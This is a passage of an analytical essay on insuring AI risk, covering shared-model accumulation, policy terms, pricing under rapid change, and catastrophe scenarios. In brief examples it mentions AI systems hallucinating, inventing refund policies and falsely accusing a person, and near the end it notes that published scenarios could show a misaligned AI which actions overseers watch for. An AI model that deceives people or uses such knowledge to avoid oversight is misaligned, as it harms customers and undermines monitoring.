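Cyber insurers call a shared technology a "single point of failure" if its failure could disrupt many companies. In 2024, Guy Carpenter warned that a compromised AI model could become one for all the customers using it. It also warned about large collections of training data, which attackers could steal from one place, and AI systems with high-level access to companies' security software.

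The following year, however, Guy Carpenter's analysts argued that AI did not yet qualify. Two leading cyber-modelling companies, CyberCube and Cyence, agreed, according to *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, the Casualty Actuarial Society's account of one of its meetings. They thought companies had not deployed AI widely enough and too little of their revenue depended on it. They expected AI mainly to make familiar attacks more frequent and more severe. One analyst added that the distinction could blur if a hacker who once managed ten attacks a week could carry out a hundred.

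CyberCube's position had changed by 2026. Laux and colleagues, who work there, write that thousands of organizations now rely on a handful of models. They divide AI losses into six types: legal exposure from a model's design, bad information, bad decisions, physical harm, attacks that exploit people or machines, and failures in the AI supply chain. They consider supply-chain failures among the most systemic, because one could affect every user of a model. CyberCube sells catastrophe models to insurers, so it benefits if they take the risk seriously. But businesses' dependence on AI has grown quickly. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI rose by more than 300% in 2025.

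The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re adds that losses from a shared model could cross industries and national borders. Spreading policies around the world, which helps reinsurers manage earthquake risk, would then help little with AI risk. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, also reports the broker's finding that AI vendors often limit their liability by contract. Much of the cost of a model failure therefore stays with the businesses that used the model, and a single error can lead to thousands of claims with many insurers.

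Leung and colleagues base their view that a shared model is the one truly new difficulty on a survey of the market in May 2026. They used insurers' public statements to code 55 kinds of AI threat against 26 insurance products and exclusion regimes. They then tested eight threats against their criteria for insurability, and only dependence on a few foundation models clearly failed the criterion that losses be independent. No product they examined covered losses that accumulate across many insurers.

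Their table lists hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, as passing the independence test. This seems too generous, because one of their examples of a provider failure is an update that makes a model hallucinate on a certain kind of question. Hallucinations are independent only if they arise separately in each business, and an insurer can't assume that when its customers share a model.

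Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk from AI is low for now, or manageable through exclusions, because most deployments are narrow and the market is young. They expect this to change quickly. Leung and colleagues say it would count against their view if a major provider failure caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market.

### What NotPetya and CrowdStrike show

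Two earlier software disasters give some idea of the possible scale. In June 2017, attackers hid destructive code, known as NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to large companies around the world, including the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. Property Claim Services, which collects data on insurers' losses, put the insured part at about $3 billion. Most of that fell on property policies that did not mention cyberattacks, an early case of the silent cover that insurers now fear with AI.

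In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count, with no attacker involved. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by the insurer Parametrix of $5.4 billion in direct losses for Fortune 500 companies alone. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. The share was low partly because cyber policies often pay for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours, and partly because many large companies had high deductibles. CyberCube's early estimate of insured losses worldwide was $400 million to $1.5 billion.

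Both events show that a single supplier's update can reach thousands of organizations in different industries and countries within hours, and that private insurers can survive the losses. Hurricane Ian in 2022 cost insurers more than $50 billion, many times as much as either event. But losses from an AI failure could be larger than those from either event.

AI losses might be larger than cyber losses because the damage may be harder to reverse. The researcher Tom Johansmeyer has argued that the cost of cyber events is limited because people can usually reverse the damage. CrowdStrike's customers, for example, could restart their computers once they had removed a faulty file. At the 2025 meeting, Jess Fung of Guy Carpenter suggested that this argument might apply less well to language models. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that a Norwegian man murdered his children, and OpenAI could apparently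 block the statement but not erase it. Little money was at stake in that case, but a payment that an AI agent has sent to a criminal, or a drug dose that a patient has already taken, would be just as hard to reverse and could cost far more.

AI failures may also be harder to notice. When CrowdStrike's update crashed millions of computers, their owners knew within minutes. A model that wrongly rejected 2% of loan applications could go unnoticed for months, harming more applicants every day. But AI companies replace much of their technology every few months, which Trout and colleagues think makes it less likely that a hidden defect will produce claims for decades, as some toxic products have.

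### Can contract terms limit the damage?

Insurers already limit accumulation through policy terms, mainly low limits and exclusions, which Trout and colleagues call blunt but effective. These methods help most with outages and much less with models that give wrong answers.

A sublimit caps what a policy pays for one kind of loss. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders with limits of $10 million each. If one failure used up every limit, the insurer would owe $100 billion. A sublimit of $250,000 for failures at a model provider would reduce that to $2.5 billion. The policyholders would still claim at the same time, but the insurer would know its worst case and could hold capital or buy reinsurance for it. Customers would bear any losses above the sublimit, so a business that lost $5 million in an outage would recover only 5% of it.

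An exclusion for upstream failures, meaning failures at the company that supplies the model, removes these losses from the policy. It is easy to apply to an outage, because the major providers publish status pages and accounts of what went wrong. It is much harder to apply to a wrong answer. If a travel company's AI agent promises refunds that don't exist, the fault could lie in the model, the company's instructions to it, the data the company used to adjust it, or an old document the agent looked up.

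To find out, an investigator would have to run the same requests on the original model without the company's additions, then check each addition separately. Trout and colleagues conclude that the exclusion is effectively unenforceable unless the policy also requires the business to keep the necessary logs. Even with logs, the provider may have retired the model by the time the claim arrives, and models can answer the same question differently each time. Insurers generally have to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing evidence usually hurts them. Few claims would be large enough to justify a full investigation. After a faulty update, an insurer could therefore pay thousands of small claims that it thought it had excluded.

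A sublimit for provider failures has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide whether the sublimit or the full limit applies. A low limit on the whole policy avoids this question but gives customers less cover for everything else.

Aggregation clauses set out when several losses count as one. After the September 11 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. The same kind of question would arise for the earlier reinsurance layer of $200 million in excess of $100 million if a faulty model caused 1,000 claims of $300,000 each on one insurer's policies.

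| How the contract counts the claims | Insurer pays | Reinsurers pay |
|---|---|---|
| One event of $300 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Two events of $150 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| 1,000 events of $300,000 | $300 million | Nothing |

The total is $300 million in every row. An aggregation clause in a reinsurance contract determines who pays for the accumulated losses but doesn't reduce them. An aggregation clause in an insurer's own policies can reduce the total by applying a single limit to all of one customer's related losses.

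To decide whether several losses count as one, courts have traditionally asked whether they happened at about the same time and place. That test is of little use when one model answers questions in fifty countries for six months. Trout and colleagues suggest naming the unifying cause in the contract. For example, it could state whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset count as a single loss. That would settle some disputes in advance, though the parties would still need evidence that the dataset caused the hallucinations.

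Spreading policyholders across AI providers is the only one of these measures that makes the shared failure smaller. Suppose each provider has a 1% chance per year of a failure that causes a claim from every business that depends on it. An insurer whose 10,000 policyholders all use one provider has a 1% chance of 10,000 claims. If the policyholders are split evenly among three providers that fail independently, the chance that at least one fails rises to about 3%, but each failure causes only about 3,333 claims. The expected number of claims stays the same, but the number in a one-in-200 year falls by two-thirds. Spreading the risk much further would be difficult because three providers hold most of the market.

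Each business can also protect itself by keeping a second provider ready. Leung and colleagues consider this feasible now, provided the backup is more than nominal. An insurer could ask for a test in which the business switches providers and keeps working. Switching helps in an outage but not with a wrong answer that nobody has noticed. It could also fail if thousands of businesses moved to the same backup at once and overloaded it. A second provider offers little protection against a flaw in a protocol that both providers use or a court ruling that applies to every developer.

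An insurer would have to know which models its customers depend on, including through other companies' software, to use provider diversity in its pricing. Trout and colleagues report that nobody tracks this systematically. A law firm might buy its research tool from one vendor and its billing agent from another, and the firm and its insurer may not know that both products use the same model.

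## What happens to the price when the risk keeps changing?

An insurer that knew which models its customers used would still have to estimate how often those models would cause losses next year. Most insurance prices start from past claims, so they work only if the risk stays the same or changes in a way the insurer can predict. Life expectancy has changed for as long as insurers have sold annuities, and they have learned to handle that. But AI is changing much faster, and insurers have far less data on it.

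### Known trends, unknown trends and breaks

Insurers can easily price a known trend. If repair costs rise by a steady 5% a year, a car insurer can add 5% to last year's claims to predict roughly what this year's will be.

With an unknown trend, the insurer can see that the risk is changing but not how fast. This is harder because a wrong guess affects every policy in the same direction. In the earlier pool, each policy had a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 claim. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that this probability has doubled to 2%. The table shows the capital it needs per policy, above the expected loss, to meet the one-in-200 standard.

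| Policies in the pool | Probability known to be 1% | One chance in ten that it is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3,000 | $3,900 |
| 10,000 | about $270 | about $1,130 |
| 1,000,000 | about $26 | about $920 |

Growing from 10,000 policies to a million cuts an insurer's capital per policy by 90% if the insurer knows the probability, but by less than a fifth if it doesn't. In the second case, no number of policies can bring the capital per policy below $900.

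In general, let σ be the standard deviation of the loss on one policy when the trend is known, and τ the standard deviation of the insurer's own uncertainty about the expected loss per policy. With n policies, the variance of the average loss is

τ² + σ²/n

As with correlated losses, more policies shrink only the second term.

A sudden break is a change that couldn't be predicted from past claims, such as a new kind of attack or an unexpected court ruling. After one, even a perfect estimate of the old trend gives the wrong forecast. The insurer also can't tell at first whether the change is permanent, so it doesn't know how much of its old data it can still use.

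### A price based on the last three years

Suppose an insurer's AI claims cost $1 million, $2 million and $4 million in the last three years because their frequency doubled each year. If the doubling continues, next year's expected loss is $8 million, and a price based on the three-year average of $2.33 million would cover only about 29% of it.

The error depends heavily on the speed of the trend:

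| Yearly change in claims | Share of next year's expected loss that a three-year average covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5% fall | 103% |
| 5% rise | 91% |
| 30% rise | 61% |
| 60% rise | 42% |
| 100% rise | 29% |

If the risk grows 5% a year, an ordinary risk load would make up the difference, but if it grows 100% a year, the insurer would need a load more than twice its estimated loss to break even.

An insurer that sees claims double each year, reaching $4 million in the third, can charge $8 million for the fourth. But three years of claims are weak evidence about the next. If the growth stops, the expected loss is $4 million, and a rival that realizes this can sell the same cover for half the price. If claims quadruple instead, the expected loss is $16 million, and the insurer has collected half of what it needs.

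### How insurers live with changing death rates

Annuity companies promise payments that can last for decades without knowing how fast death rates will fall. In the United Kingdom, many of them use a projection model from the Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), a company owned by the actuaries' professional body. The model takes death rates in England and Wales, currently from 1985 to 2025, and smooths out short-term jumps to estimate how fast rates are falling now at each age. It then gradually blends that pace into a long-term rate of improvement.

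Each user has to choose the long-term rate, which doesn't come from data. The CMI makes no recommendation, though 1.5% a year is a common choice. With the death rates from the earlier longevity swap, a 65-year-old can expect to live about 19.3 more years if those rates fall by 0.5% a year, and about 21.3 if they fall by 2%. Ignoring interest, the pension costs about 10% more in the second case. Yet after one year the two assumptions give death rates that differ by only about 1.5%, so an insurer may need many years of claims to find out which was closer.

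British actuaries have faced almost exactly this problem. Death rates fell by more than 2% a year for most of 2002 to 2011, but by only about 0.5% a year in the five-year periods ending in 2015 to 2019. Projections made during the faster decline overestimated how long people would live. Life expectancy at 65 is around 18 months lower in the 2025 version of the CMI Model than in the first, from 2009, according to Actuarial Post's *CMI Model shows further rise in cohort life expectancy*. The estimate is lower because death rates have fallen more slowly than the 2009 version projected, not because people are dying younger.

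The model's users learned of the 18 months gradually. Most new versions after 2015 lowered projected life expectancy again, so the projections stayed too high for years. One likely reason is that flu and cold winters make death rates vary from year to year, which hides a change in the trend.

The latest revisions raised life expectancy instead. The 2025 model added about eight weeks at age 65 for men and six for women. LCP's *Are life expectancies bouncing back?* puts the combined rise from the last two versions at three to four months. LCP expects the next version in March 2027. Adopting the 2025 model would increase a typical pension plan's liabilities by around 0.5%, according to a WTW estimate in Pensions Age's *Updated CMI model to lead to longer life expectancies for most schemes*.

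COVID-19 disrupted the trend in death rates only temporarily. Death rates in England and Wales were around 10% above their 2015–2019 average in 2020 and 4% above it in 2021, but by 2025 they were 6% below it. A model that treated 2020 as the start of a new trend would have been badly wrong. The CMI responded by letting users give exceptional years little or no weight, and later added a separate component for the pandemic.

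### Why this much change is tolerable

Slow drift matters most, because an insurer can't raise the price of an annuity it has already sold. The 18-month revision took place over sixteen years, an average of about five weeks a year. European insurers must already hold capital for a sudden 20% fall in death rates, which would add about 22 months to life expectancy at 65, more than the whole revision. If the projections had instead been 18 months too low, annuity companies could have paid for the error from that capital.

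Insurers also have four decades of records covering a whole population, and there is seldom any doubt about whether a person has died. Regular updates keep errors from building up unnoticed. Insurance Business expects many insurers to use the new projections for their central estimates, but to keep reviewing their capital margins and not relax them after a few good years.

Even so, good national data can give the wrong trend for an insurer's own customers. Between 2001 and 2020, death rates at ages 65 to 89 fell about 1.5 percentage points a year faster in less deprived areas of England and Wales than in more deprived ones. Pension plan members and insurance customers tend to come from the less deprived areas. In the earlier example, a gap of that size, if it lasted, made a difference of two years of life.

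### How fast AI is changing

The most recent measurement of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. After spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, METR reported in November 2026 that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company made about two years of progress in one, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research and found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year, CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports.

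This is a change in the trend itself, so an insurer that had correctly measured the old pace would now be using the wrong one. It might also struggle to measure the new pace. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, and Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe it.

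Another common measure shows how uncertain such trends can be. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its set of tasks with a larger one, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over a year, the task length would grow 4.6-fold at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one.

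Measurements of individual models are even less certain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

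Progress on benchmarks may also overstate how quickly AI is changing ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October, the length of the real research tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. Insurers pay for failures in real work, so this slower trend may be more relevant to them.

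Neither trend gives a growth rate for losses. A better model might make fewer mistakes answering customers' questions, so its owner might let it issue refunds.

### Are AI losses growing too?

Counts of AI incidents are closer to what an insurer needs. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, compared four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits and found growth of 29.7% to 62.2% a year. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* also reports his warning that insurers shouldn't read these figures as estimates of losses, because they reflect how people report incidents, how many businesses use AI and what each database covers, as well as the underlying risk.

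The range would be a problem even without that warning. If claims grew at those rates, a price based on a three-year average would cover 61% of the next year's expected loss at the low end of the range and 41% at the high end.

One widely used count of AI incidents, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, rose from 179 in 2023 to 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. An insurer that used the three-year average of 313 as its forecast for 2026 would expect far fewer incidents than were counted in 2025. Claims are harder to count. AI would not yet rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, according to a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial that is summarized in IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk and are only the tip of the iceberg* (2026). But insurers may record some AI losses as cyber, product liability or crime claims, and AI's part in a loss can be hard to identify.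 Better record-keeping alone could therefore make AI claims appear to surge.

### Incidents compared with usage

More incidents don't necessarily mean that AI is becoming less reliable, because people also use it much more. Trout and colleagues tried to construct an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They combined four sources into an index of incidents:

- publicly reported incidents involving generative AI
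- OpenAI's figures on harmful content and its removal
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports of child abuse material
- lawsuits over generative AI

A second index measured usage. Trout and colleagues used the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models processed, and business spending on access to models. They scaled each series to its 2023 level where they had one, then averaged them, counting business spending twice.

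By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. To check that no single source explained the result, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each source, and then without each pair of sources. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception measured incidents using only the companies' own figures, which had large gaps for 2023.

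The direction of the result is plausible, but the size of the fall is much less certain. The index has only three yearly points and mixes actual harm with misuse that companies stopped. Most of the usage data concerns consumers, while insurers mainly cover businesses, which have good reason not to disclose their failures. Only one comparison takes both numbers from the same company. The ratio of OpenAI's content moderation figures to ChatGPT messages fell by just 12.5% from 2024 to 2025. Better detection may have hidden some of the improvement, but 12.5% is far below 80%.

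The total number of incidents nearly doubled each year because usage more than quadrupled. Even an 80% fall in incidents per unit of usage would not have reduced the total. An insurer that charges each business a flat premium has to absorb that growth, so Trout and colleagues recommend tying premiums to how much AI a customer uses. But an insurer that charged for each unit of usage at the previous year's rate would collect more than twice what it needed if the cost per incident stayed the same.

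However, the cost per incident may have risen. In 2022, the best-known AI failure was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues take cases like these as a sign that the worst losses are growing. If the average cost of an incident had risen fivefold from 2023 to 2025, the expected loss per unit of usage would hardly have changed.

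### If safeguards make losses rarer

If the risk were falling, past claims would overstate future losses. If claims halved every year, a price based on the average of the last three years would be almost five times the next year's expected loss. An insurer could earn large profits until its rivals noticed.

AI could plausibly follow this path as developers keep making models more accurate and businesses learn which jobs they can safely give to AI. Cyber insurance offers some encouraging evidence. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which losses among insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with about 250% across the economy. Some of that gap could come from insurers turning away the riskiest companies, which would reduce insurers' losses without making the economy as a whole safer.

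Safeguards may be better at preventing common failures than rare ones. For example, a filter that catches most false refund promises would reduce small claims but do little about a flaw that affects every customer of a model. The insurer's claims would then fall for several years while the largest possible loss stayed the same or grew. The insurer would also have fewer small claims to learn from.

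### Can insurers simply change the price every year?

AI policies usually last a year, so an insurer can charge more at renewal or refuse to renew. In this respect, AI is easier to insure than longevity, where the insurer may have to keep one price for forty years. Annual repricing is the best answer to the argument that AI changes too fast to insure, but how well it works depends on how the insurer sets the new price.

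Suppose claim frequency rises smoothly and doubles every year. Whenever the insurer sets its prices, it knows the current frequency exactly but makes no allowance for further growth.

| Policies and repricing | Share of the expected loss that premiums cover |
|---|---|
| One-year policies, new prices once a year | 48% |
| One-year policies, new prices every three months | 63% |
| One-year policies, new prices every day | 69% |
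| Three-month policies, new prices every three months | 84% |

The first figure is so low because the insurer sells policies throughout the year. A policy that starts in December at January's price runs until the following December. Reinsurers have the same problem, since a one-year contract that covers every policy an insurer sells during the year can produce losses for almost two years.

An insurer can do much better by also forecasting the growth. If it reprices every day and correctly expects claims to double, its premiums cover the whole expected loss. If claims triple instead, the premiums still cover 79% of it. Frequent repricing therefore shrinks a huge pricing error to one that a reasonable risk load could cover, as long as claims arrive quickly and the growth is fairly smooth.

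The risk can change a lot between renewals. Between February 4 and May 8, 2026, METR added results for six new models to its list. A customer-service agent that answered questions when its owner bought the policy might be running on a different model three months later and have permission to make payments. Insurers could require customers to report such changes, or test the agent again during the year and adjust the premium.

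The first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025. An update followed in October because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Insurers face a similar problem with cyber risk. They have always relied on having time to adjust their prices between the appearance of a new risk and the losses it causes. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026) argues that AI shortens this time by finding and exploiting software flaws faster than companies can fix them.

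Repricing also leaves part of the risk with the customer. A one-year AI policy protects a business against a loss this year but not against the risk getting worse, whereas an annuity protects its holder against the whole trend in life expectancy. If the price doubled every year, a business that paid $10,000 in the first year would pay $160,000 in the fifth. It could also lose its cover entirely after it had come to depend on AI.

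### Claims that arrive years later

An insurer can't correct its prices until it learns about its losses, and liability claims can take years. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer bad advice in 2022, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay in 2024. That case involved only a few hundred dollars. Trout and colleagues think wrongful death suits against AI companies could each settle for millions or tens of millions, and those suits may take longer.

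A price based on past claims is even further below the expected loss when claims arrive late. Suppose the harm from AI doubles every year and each claim arrives two years after the harm. The last three years of claims then come from harm that happened three to five years before the year the insurer is pricing. A price based on their average covers about 7% of the expected loss, compared with 29% if claims arrived without delay. By the time the first claims from that year arrive, the insurer has sold two more years of insurance at prices that are also too low.

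The type of policy determines who bears this risk. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, whenever the victim makes a claim, so the insurer can't raise the premium later to pay for it. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during the policy year, so the insurer can adjust the premium at the next renewal. This makes a changing risk much easier to price. But a business whose AI system harmed people two years ago may be unable to get coverage once the lawsuits begin.

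Claims-made policies are common in cyber and professional liability insurance, while general liability policies usually cover occurrences. An insurer that plans to reprice AI risk every year should therefore prefer claims-made terms and worry about AI losses that fall under its older general liability policies.

### What ransomware did to cyber insurers

Cyber insurers have already faced a sharp rise in risk from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money to release them. These attacks had become more common and more expensive by 2019, and losses surged in 2020 and 2021. Insurers had set their prices when losses were lower, often using a questionnaire that customers filled in once a year.

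Trout and colleagues track the loss ratios of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, meaning the share of premiums that goes to claims and the legal costs of handling them. At the worst point, the quarter of insurers with the highest ratios spent 101% of their premiums on these costs, before paying salaries and other expenses. The gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, so the same attacks hurt some insurers far more than others. Trout and colleagues attribute lower loss ratios to stricter selection of customers and help with their security, as well as better pricing.

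The market recovered within a few years. Insurers raised premiums, the gap between the best and worst insurers narrowed again, and many of them began to scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses. Annual repricing worked as its supporters say it can, though customers paid for the correction through the higher premiums.

Several features of ransomware helped. Victims know about an attack almost at once because the criminals demand payment, so insurers saw the trend early. Companies could adopt protections that already existed, such as backups and a second login step. The losses were also small compared with insurers' total capital. A loss ratio of 101% wipes out a year's profit on one line of business, but an insurer can survive it and charge more the next year. If an AI failure cost insurers twenty times the premiums they had collected for the cover, some of them might go bankrupt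 before they could raise prices.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature. If insurers took even five years to learn about AI, they would be setting prices for models that no longer existed.

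## Can a disaster that has never happened be priced?

Cyber insurers could learn from many ransomware claims, but they would have no claims from an AI catastrophe until one happened. Insurers already cover other disasters that have never happened, such as a radioactive bomb in a large city. They set the price by describing or simulating the event and estimating what it would cost. This works best for storms, because physics and long records narrow the possibilities. For AI, insurers would have to fill most of the gaps in the evidence with judgment.

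### How a storm model turns events into a price

A catastrophe model estimates losses from disasters, including ones larger than any on record. To build one for hurricanes, modellers create a catalogue of thousands of imaginary storms. Weather records and physics limit where the storms can form, which paths they can take and how strong they can get. Modellers give each storm a yearly probability and adjust the probabilities until the whole catalogue matches the historical record. A computer then calculates the wind speed at every insured building in every storm, and uses engineering studies and old claims to estimate the damage. It applies the terms of each policy to find what the insurer would owe.

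The table shows a tiny catalogue for the Florida insurer discussed earlier, whose reinsurance layer covers up to $200 million of losses above the first $100 million. It leaves out years with two storms.

| Storm | Chance per year | Insurer's loss | Chance per year of a loss at least this large | Reinsurers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | $500 million | 0.2% (one in 500) | $200 million |
| B | 0.8% | $300 million | 1% (one in 100) | $200 million |
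| C | 2% | $180 million | 3% (one in 33) | $80 million |
| D | 10% | $40 million | 13% (one in 8) | Nothing |

The fourth column is the loss curve, which insurers call an exceedance curve. Multiplying each loss by its chance and adding the results gives the insurer's expected loss, $11 million a year. The same calculation for the last column gives the reinsurers' expected loss, $3.6 million a year. The earlier, simpler calculation gave $2 million because it left out storms like C, which use up only part of the layer.

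A real model might simulate 10,000 years, with storms striking at random in each. The modellers rank the years by total loss, and the 50th worst is the one-in-200-year loss. Cyber modellers do the same with data breaches, cloud outages and other attacks. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), their loss curves typically run from the one-in-20-year loss to the one-in-1,000-year loss.

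Insurers have no list of possible AI disasters, and no estimates of how often each would happen or how much it would cost. The costs are the easiest to estimate, because an outage or an epidemic does much the same damage whether or not AI caused it. Listing the events is harder, because no law of physics limits what people might do with a more capable model.

Frequencies are the hardest to estimate. No AI catastrophe has occurred in the four years or so since OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the true chance of one were 0.1% a year, the probability of four years without one would be 99.6%. At 0.5% a year it would be 98%, and at 2% it would be 92%. The record so far fits all three rates almost equally well, though the expected loss at 2% is twenty times the expected loss at 0.1%.

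### What insurers do about terrorism

The US government already collects cost estimates for hypothetical disasters. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government shares very large insured losses from terrorism. In an annual data call, the Treasury describes an attack that has never happened and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them.

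The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes the latest hypothetical attack for which insurers calculate their losses. On a Tuesday morning, terrorists hijack a cargo jet and blow it up above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The explosion hits eleven of them and kills 40% of the insured workers within 500 metres. At the same time, malware disables a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours, and the last quarter after a week. Each insurer works out its losses on property, workers' compensation and cyber policies, and how much of the total its reinsurers and the government would pay. The Treasury estimates that the whole form takes about 90 hours to complete.

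The insurers' estimated losses for 2026 totaled about $14.6 billion: $5.6 billion for foreign insurers that sell specialist cover in the United States, $4.7 billion for captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure), and $4.2 billion for the larger American insurers. Almost $13 billion of the total was cyber losses, so the exploding plane contributed little. The Treasury told each insurer to choose whichever cloud provider would cause it the largest loss. Different insurers may have chosen different providers, so the total probably overstates the insured loss from a single attack of this kind.

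Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They argue that existing war games about AI seldom produce systematic estimates of loss, while insurers have the actuaries and computing power to do so and are used to making estimates with money at stake. A national exercise would also reach more of the market than the disaster scenario exercises at Lloyd's of London, which involved 57 underwriting firms in 2023. The terrorism data call covered an estimated 700 or more insurers in 2017 and gets a response rate of at least 90%. The terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar exercise, in which each AI scenario would include a probable maximum loss, a one-in-100-year or one-in-250-year loss, and an account of how losses would spread from one company to another.

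An AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, while the data call asks about one attack in one place. Carpenter and colleagues accept this concern but reply that the damage would still consist of things insurers know how to value, such as deaths, closed businesses and broken equipment. They add that the method can handle very large events, since one earlier terrorism scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. In the autumn of 2001, many people thought terrorism was uninsurable too.

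These replies are convincing about costs but not about frequencies. The Treasury doesn't ask insurers how likely the attack is. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears about AI by giving less weight to implausible disasters, but an insurer that estimates only the cost of a disaster hasn't judged how plausible it is. In an AI version, insurers would also have to estimate the disaster's probability.

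A similar survey of insurers about AI losses would also need a question about lawsuits. The Treasury tells insurers to leave legal liability out of their terrorism estimates because they can't reasonably predict who would sue whom after an attack. This omission is tolerable for terrorism, since liability claims made up about 12% of the losses from September 11. But liability to victims could be most of what a frontier AI developer wants to insure.

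### Dark speculation

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, add the missing probabilities. They divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has yet imagined. Their procedure moves events from the third group into the second:

1. An agency, which could be a government office, an insurer or a nonprofit, writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe.
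2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a new total.
5. It publishes the story and the numbers.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

In one sample scenario, a terrorist uses an AI model's help to make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, exposing 5,000 passengers. Underwriters can use these details to estimate medical costs and lost business. The scenario also shows where someone could have stopped the attack, for instance by noticing the terrorist's requests to the model.

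The mathematics is the standard insurance model of frequency and severity. If disasters of one kind happen λ times a year on average and cost ξ each on average, the expected loss is λξ a year. With a subscript of 1 for observed disasters and 2 for imagined ones, the total that the process can estimate is

λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂

An analyst who doesn't speculate may still happen to think of some of the imagined disasters. If π is the share that the analyst takes into account, the analyst's estimate is too low by

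(1 − π)λ₂ξ₂

For example, suppose AI failures costing $500 million happen once every five years, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. The underwriters also judge that an imagined $40 billion disaster has a one-in-200 chance of happening each year, which adds $200 million, for a total of $300 million. An analyst who counts a quarter of the imagined risk gets $150 million. Counting the imagined disaster in full triples the expected loss, but it raises the standard deviation of yearly losses from about $220 million to $2.8 billion, and the risk load depends mainly on the standard deviation.

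This calculation measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' own estimate, which may be wrong. If the real chance of the $40 billion disaster is one in 2,000, the true expected loss is $120 million a year. An analyst who ignored the disaster would produce an estimate $20 million too low, while the speculative process would produce one $180 million too high. Speculation makes the estimate worse in this case, although Carpenter and colleagues write that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios.

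They guard against exaggeration by separating the people who write the stories from the underwriters. An author has reasons to make a story dramatic, but an independent underwriter can read it sceptically and give it a very low frequency. This should help, but the underwriters get no feedback. Storm underwriters lose customers if they charge too much and eventually lose money if they charge too little, whereas an estimate for an AI catastrophe could be wrong by a factor of ten for decades before anyone found out. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the cost estimates but assume that the errors average out to zero, which won't happen if underwriters share the same mistaken belief about AI.

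Detail also makes probabilities harder to interpret. The chance of a nerve agent attack on those particular subway trains on that particular morning is practically zero, so the underwriters have to estimate the frequency of the whole class of attacks that the story represents. A second story about an attack on a Chicago train might belong to the same class. Storm modellers avoid counting the same risk twice by giving each simulated storm a share of the total frequency. For AI, someone would have to decide which disasters belong to the same class.

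Carpenter and colleagues name further limits. They treat disasters as independent, though one successful attack may inspire others, and damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. Writers tend to imagine events like those they already know. Publishing a story could help a criminal, or show an AI system with harmful goals which of its actions people are watching for. Running more rounds would not put a price on a disaster that nobody has imagined.

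### Averaging the experts

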